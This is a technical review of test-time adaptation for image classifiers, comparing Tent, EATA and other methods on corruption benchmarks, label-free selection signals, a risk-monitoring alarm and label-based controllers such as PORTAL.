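Benchmark averages are a poor basis for deciding in advance whether to adapt. In August 2026, Guha Majumdar and Saha compared new normalisation statistics alone, Tent, and their own reimplementation of EATA on each of the 75 versions of CIFAR-10-C. The table gives each method's average gain in accuracy over the source model.

| Gain (points) | New statistics only | Tent | EATA |
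|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 25.9 | 28.0 | 26.1 |
| Blur | 14.4 | 15.4 | 14.5 |
| Digital effects | 7.3 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| Weather effects | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Severity 1–2 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Severity 3 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 11.6 |
| Severity 4–5 | 19.4 | 21.0 | 19.5 |

The methods helped most where the source model was worst. Under severe impulse noise, the hardest condition, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 63.7% with new statistics and to 67.0% with Tent. Tent lowered accuracy on some mild corruptions, but the loss continued past severity 1 only for brightness changes, where it lasted up to severity 3. The losses were small. On the mildest brightness change, accuracy fell by 1.1 points with Tent and 0.8 with new statistics.

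The benchmark weights all 75 conditions equally, but they do not occur equally often for a real camera. Suppose a camera's pictures have either the mildest brightness change or severe impulse noise, and Tent starts from a fresh copy of the model each time the condition changes, as in this study. Tent then loses 1.1 points of accuracy on the brightness change and gains 39.9 on the noise, so it raises average accuracy only if more than about 3% of the pictures are noisy.

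EATA's results differed from those of new statistics alone by only 0.09 points on average. EATA skips a picture if the cosine similarity between the picture's predicted probabilities and the average of earlier ones exceeds a threshold, here 0.05. This rule is a likelier cause of the small difference than the filter for uncertain pictures, which Guha Majumdar and Saha suspect left little to learn from. With ten equally common classes, the average is about 10% per class, and even a completely certain prediction has a similarity of 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 to it, so EATA would skip nearly every picture after the first batch. With 1,000 classes, the same prediction would have a similarity of 0.03 and pass. In the long stream without resets, EATA scored 72.46% on both visits to Gaussian noise, the same as new statistics alone, so it probably looked stable because it had almost stopped updating.

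Batch size affected the results less than the type of corruption did. The next table shows results averaged over six corruptions at severities 3 and 5, where the source model scored 68.5%.

| Batch size | New statistics only | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 82.3 | 83.8 | 82.3 |
| 128 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 83.4 |
| 512 | 83.6 | 84.8 | 83.8 |

Using new statistics gave better results as batch size increased in all 12 combinations of corruption and severity, while Tent improved steadily in only five. In the other seven, Tent did best with batches of 128. This may be because larger batches give better statistics but fewer gradient steps, about 20 for 10,000 pictures with batches of 512 compared with 313 with batches of 32. The study did not vary the number of steps separately, so this explanation is a guess. It also tested only one network and no batch smaller than 32.

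### Shifts that updates failed to repair

Corruption benchmarks apply the same kind of disturbance to every picture, which suits methods that correct a mean and a variance. The re-collected test set CIFAR-10.1 has no common disturbance. In the TTT++ experiments of Liu and colleagues, the frozen model's error on it was 12.1%. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics from the test pictures raised the error to 14.1%, and Tent's gradient steps lowered it only to 13.4%. Liu and colleagues explain that methods based on batch normalisation assume that all pictures, and all positions within a picture, have shifted in a similar way. Without such a shift, the model replaces good stored statistics with noisier ones. The set has only about 2,000 pictures, so Tent made about 26 more errors than the frozen model.

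Tent did more damage on the shift from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, where it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Wang and colleagues found that one pass of Tent cut the error from 18.2% to 10.0% on the reverse shift, from house numbers to handwritten digits. Lower error on the house numbers was possible, since two methods that trained on labelled handwritten digits and unlabelled house numbers together reached 45.5% and 38.7%.

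Low source accuracy alone does not explain the failure. Tent raised a network's accuracy on severely corrupted ImageNet from 18.0% to 42.6%, although that network started below the digit model's 28.7%. However, 18% is 180 times chance with 1,000 classes, while 28.7% is less than three times chance with ten. The digit model's predictions may have contained too little information for entropy minimisation to work.

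Adaptation can lower accuracy even with well-chosen settings. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) tested seven methods on DomainNet-126, which has images of 126 kinds of object in four visual styles. The frozen model scored 54.7%. Six of the methods scored lower, even though the researchers chose the best settings for each using the test labels. Only AdaContrast, which updates all the weights on a contrastive loss, did better, at 56.5%. The batches held only ten images, which is few for a batch-normalised network, so larger batches might have changed some of these results.

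### Why published gains can be too high

Most papers on test-time updates list their final learning rate and other settings without explaining how they were chosen, and a 2023 benchmark used the test labels to choose them. Users don't have those labels, so Cygert and colleagues compared rules for choosing settings without them. They tried eight combinations of learning rate and momentum for Tent and 16 combinations of settings for EATA. The table shows the accuracy of the combination that each rule picked.

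| How the settings were chosen | Tent, CIFAR-100-C | Tent, ImageNet-C | EATA, ImageNet-C | Tent, DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model, for comparison | 53.6 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 54.7 |
| All test labels | 60.2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 52.2 |
| 100 test labels | 59.2 | 30.3 | 32.3 | 52.0 |
| Accuracy on ordinary labelled data | 59.9 | 28.0 | 28.9 | 49.9 |
| Best settings on another benchmark | 59.6 | 31.1 | 14.6 | 52.1 |
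| Same answer for altered copies | 59.6 | 29.8 | 23.4 | 52.1 |
| Dense neighbourhoods of features | 40.8 | 28.0 | 19.3 | 49.9 |
| Lowest entropy | 5.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| Median combination | 54.5 | 28.8 | 18.7 | 50.3 |

EATA doubled the source model's accuracy on ImageNet-C with the best settings, but gained less than one point with the median combination of settings. When settings were chosen using test labels, EATA ranked second of the seven methods and Tent sixth, but Tent ranked ahead of EATA under four of the five label-free rules. Settings mattered least for MEMO, which discards its update after every image and scored between 22.6% and 25.0% on ImageNet-C under every rule.

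*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) proposes a stricter procedure of tuning a method on corruptions held out from ImageNet-C and then testing it on other datasets. Its results depended crucially on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Tuning on another benchmark worked well for Tent in the table, but it left EATA below the source model. It also failed for Tent when Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C stream ten times. Tent reached 28.7% accuracy with the transferred settings, about half the source model's accuracy, and 60.4% with the best settings.

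Researchers usually shuffle the test set, which also makes many methods look better. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, combined new normalisation statistics with an average over each picture and its mirror image. On PACS, this worked well when the four styles were mixed or came one after another. When pictures of the same class arrived together, accuracy fell to 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged model.

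Another difficulty is that a weak source model leaves more room for improvement. The table compares Tent's published results on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity.

| Error (%) | Source model | Tent | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 40.8 | 14.3 | 26.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | 29.1 | 12.6 | 16.5 |
| Guha Majumdar and Saha | 43.5 | 18.6 | 24.9 |

Liu and colleagues report the smallest reduction in error but the lowest final error, because they started from the best model. The protocols also differ, since Wang and colleagues let Tent go through the test set before predicting. A user who already has a robust model should expect a smaller gain than the headline figure. The 2021 paper on self-learning therefore recommends testing methods on the most robust models available.

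Standard evaluations also ignore how long each update takes. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* tests methods on images that arrive at a constant rate and accounts for how fast each method adapts. Under this protocol, SHOT, from 2020, did better than SAR, which is newer but slower.

### Signals that need no labels

Suppose the frozen model labels a picture "cat" and the updated model labels it "dog". The picture and both predictions would be the same whichever label was correct, so nothing computed from them can show which model is right without some further assumption. However, the two models' accuracies cannot differ by more than the share of pictures on which they disagree. If they disagree on 3% of the pictures, the update has raised or lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points.

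Entropy is the most common signal, and Wang and colleagues found on CIFAR-100-C that it also rises with the strength of the corruption. But it can't show whether a method that minimises entropy is helping, because entropy also falls when the model collapses. In the table of selection rules, choosing the model with the lowest entropy gave a nearly useless model every time.

Results on medical scans were similar. *MedAdaptAgent* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten cases in which a model that outlines organs or tumours is applied to data from a new source. New statistics, Tent, SAR and EATA each made the outlines worse in six or seven of the ten. Choosing the version with the lowest entropy replaced the original model in nine cases and made the outlines worse in five.

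Other signals fail in the same way when the method optimises them. Checking whether a model gives the same answer for altered copies of a picture worked fairly well for Tent, but AdaContrast trains on a similar signal. On ImageNet-C, selecting a version of AdaContrast with this check gave 3.9% accuracy, while the best settings reached 33.3%. Cygert and colleagues therefore suggest judging a method by a signal it does not train on. This advice can also fail on longer streams. Selecting by the neighbourhood score had worked well for AdaContrast, but when the ImageNet-R stream ran ten times, it gave a version with 7.4% accuracy.

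The neighbourhood score, one of several signals based on distances between features, is high when each picture's features lie close to those of others with the same predicted class. It is also high when a model collapses and puts all its features into one tight cluster. Distance from the training features has a different weakness, because it shows that an input is unusual but not that the answer is wrong.

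Agreement between separately trained models is a third kind of signal. Across many models, accuracy on ordinary data often predicts accuracy on shifted data along a straight line, and the rate at which pairs of models agree can follow nearly the same line. Because agreement needs no labels, a developer can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to estimate accuracy on shifted data. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) argues that test-time updates strengthen this pattern. The estimate needs several models and fails if the pattern does not hold. Two models that have both collapsed to predicting "frog" agree on every input, and two models trained on similar data may misread fog in the same way.

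### An alarm for a model that keeps changing

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, state the necessary assumption explicitly. Their program flags a prediction as uncertain if the probability of the chosen class is too low. Some flagged answers are right and some unflagged ones are wrong, so

error rate = share flagged − share flagged but right + share unflagged but wrong

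Only the first term is known during use. The program replaces the second with its value measured on ordinary labelled pictures before any updates and drops the third, which gives a lower bound on the error. The bound holds if the second term has not grown by more than the third. In the example below, the source model flagged 5% of ordinary pictures although its answers were right.

| Case | Flagged | Flagged but right | Unflagged but wrong | True error | Computed lower bound |
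|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty tracks mistakes | 40% | 5% | 5% | 40% | 35% |
| Unsure but often right | 40% | 25% | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| Confidently wrong | 10% | 3% | 40% | 47% | 5% |

The first two cases look identical without labels, but in the second the bound does not hold and may trigger a false alarm. In the third case, the bound holds but is too low to be useful. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking the assumption requires labels from the test stream.

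Each update changes the model's overall confidence, so the program then runs the new model on 1,000 labelled ordinary pictures and resets the threshold for flagging. It raises an alarm when the average bound, minus a margin for chance, exceeds the source model's error on ordinary data by more than 5 points. If the assumption holds, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 20%, however long the stream is.

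With Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT, the alarm did not go off on ordinary ImageNet images, but it did within 25 steps under severe Gaussian noise. It also detected a collapse deliberately induced by running Tent with a very high learning rate. Although a collapsed model is confident, it misclassifies nearly all of the labelled ordinary images, and the reset threshold then probably flags almost everything.

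The alarm's signal has to suit the adaptation method. For two methods that update only the classifier and rescale its weights at each step, uncertainty varied so little between images that the alarm failed under severe noise. Using the distance from an image's features to the nearest class weights instead gave a tighter bound.

The alarm also does not show whether updating was a mistake. It compares the updated model on the new data with the source model on ordinary data, so it can go off under a severe shift even if the update helped. To judge the update, a developer would have to estimate the frozen model's error on the same new data. In these experiments, the assumption failed throughout the stream in only one case, the frozen model under severe noise.

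### Spending a few labels on the decision

A small number of labels can help decide whether to adapt when these signals are not enough. Cygert and colleagues found that 100 labelled images were usually enough to choose settings that scored within a point of the best ones. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues built PORTAL, a controller that uses labels during deployment to decide, batch by batch, whether to adapt.

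1. Several candidates predict the whole batch. They include the unchanged model, the model with new normalisation statistics, and versions that average over a picture and its mirror image.
2. The program sets part of the batch aside for labelling. The choice it makes applies to the rest.
3. It groups the pictures by the candidates' answers. A picture on which all candidates agree cannot separate them.
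4. It asks a person to label a picture from the group most likely to change the choice. One label scores every candidate at once.
5. It stops when the remaining labels could not put another candidate ahead, or when the possible gain is not worth the cost of a label. It then uses the leading candidate.

A person can compare two models more reliably by labelling only pictures on which they disagree. Suppose a frozen model and its updated version disagree on 10% of pictures. Only the updated one is right on 6% of all pictures and only the frozen one on 4%, so the update raises accuracy by 2 points. With 75 randomly chosen labels, only seven or eight fall on disagreements, and a normal approximation gives a 29% chance of favouring the worse model. If all 75 labels go to disagreements, the chance is about 4%. In a test by Zhang and colleagues with real predictions and randomly chosen pictures,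 75 labels left a 24% to 39% chance of choosing the worse candidate.

On the PACS stream with pictures grouped by class, PORTAL scored 51.3%, compared with 22.6% for always adapting and 50.9% for never adapting. Using labels therefore avoided the large loss from always adapting, but improved on never adapting by only 0.4 percentage points. Other tests used a simpler rule, which switches to a new candidate only if it makes fewer mistakes on the labelled pictures than the current model. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to keeping the current model.

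| Change (points) | Always switching | Switching when labels favour it |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS | −11.3 | −0.4 |
| PACS | −5.8 | +2.3 |
| ImageNet-C | +1.4 | +0.6 |

With three labels per batch, the program turned a harmful candidate into a useful one on PACS. On ImageNet-C, where always switching helped, the rule lost more than half of the gain. A developer who knows that the shift is steady and the batches are well mixed may do better without a controller. On CIFAR-10-C, always using new statistics with mirror images scored 79.7%, while PORTAL scored 79.3% after requesting 612 labels.

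Old labels can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues simulated a stream in which the candidates' answers stayed the same but the correct labels abruptly reversed. No signal computed from the inputs or predictions could have revealed this. A controller that gave all its past labels full weight requested no new ones, and its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 22.5%. Giving old labels less weight raised accuracy to 67.7%. Biased sampling is worse in one respect, because extra labels from unrepresentative pictures only make a wrong choice more certain.

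An update that helps on the current batch is not always worth keeping. Zhang and colleagues compared a copy of the model that kept an update with one that undid it. Keeping the update gained 0.23 points on the current batch but lost 0.20 on the next.

Gu and colleagues studied whether to adapt medical models that classify images, such as eye photographs and tissue samples. They drew four small labelled sets for each of 13 pairings of a model with a new site, giving 52 decisions. Each set held 12 images, or 18 in a task with nine classes. Some candidate models were trained on those labels, so not every update was self-supervised.

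Choosing the candidate with the highest score on the labelled images made the model worse on unseen images in 13 of the 52 decisions. Gu and colleagues then replaced the pretrained model only when an image-by-image comparison on the labelled set gave evidence that the candidate was better. With the same candidates and labels, harmful replacements fell to nine, or about one in six decisions. The worst loss in AUC shrank from 0.34 to 0.18, and the average AUC rose from 0.827 to 0.839. The improvement depends on only four decisions, and the 52 decisions are not independent because they involve only 13 pairs.

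Caution can also mean missing a useful update. In the ten outlining cases without labels, the program replaced the original model only when a confidence-based score and a language model's visual comparison both favoured the new version. It accepted two updates, and both helped. It kept the original for one set of abdominal scans where the overlap with the expert's outline was 0.09, although new normalisation statistics would have raised it to 0.39.
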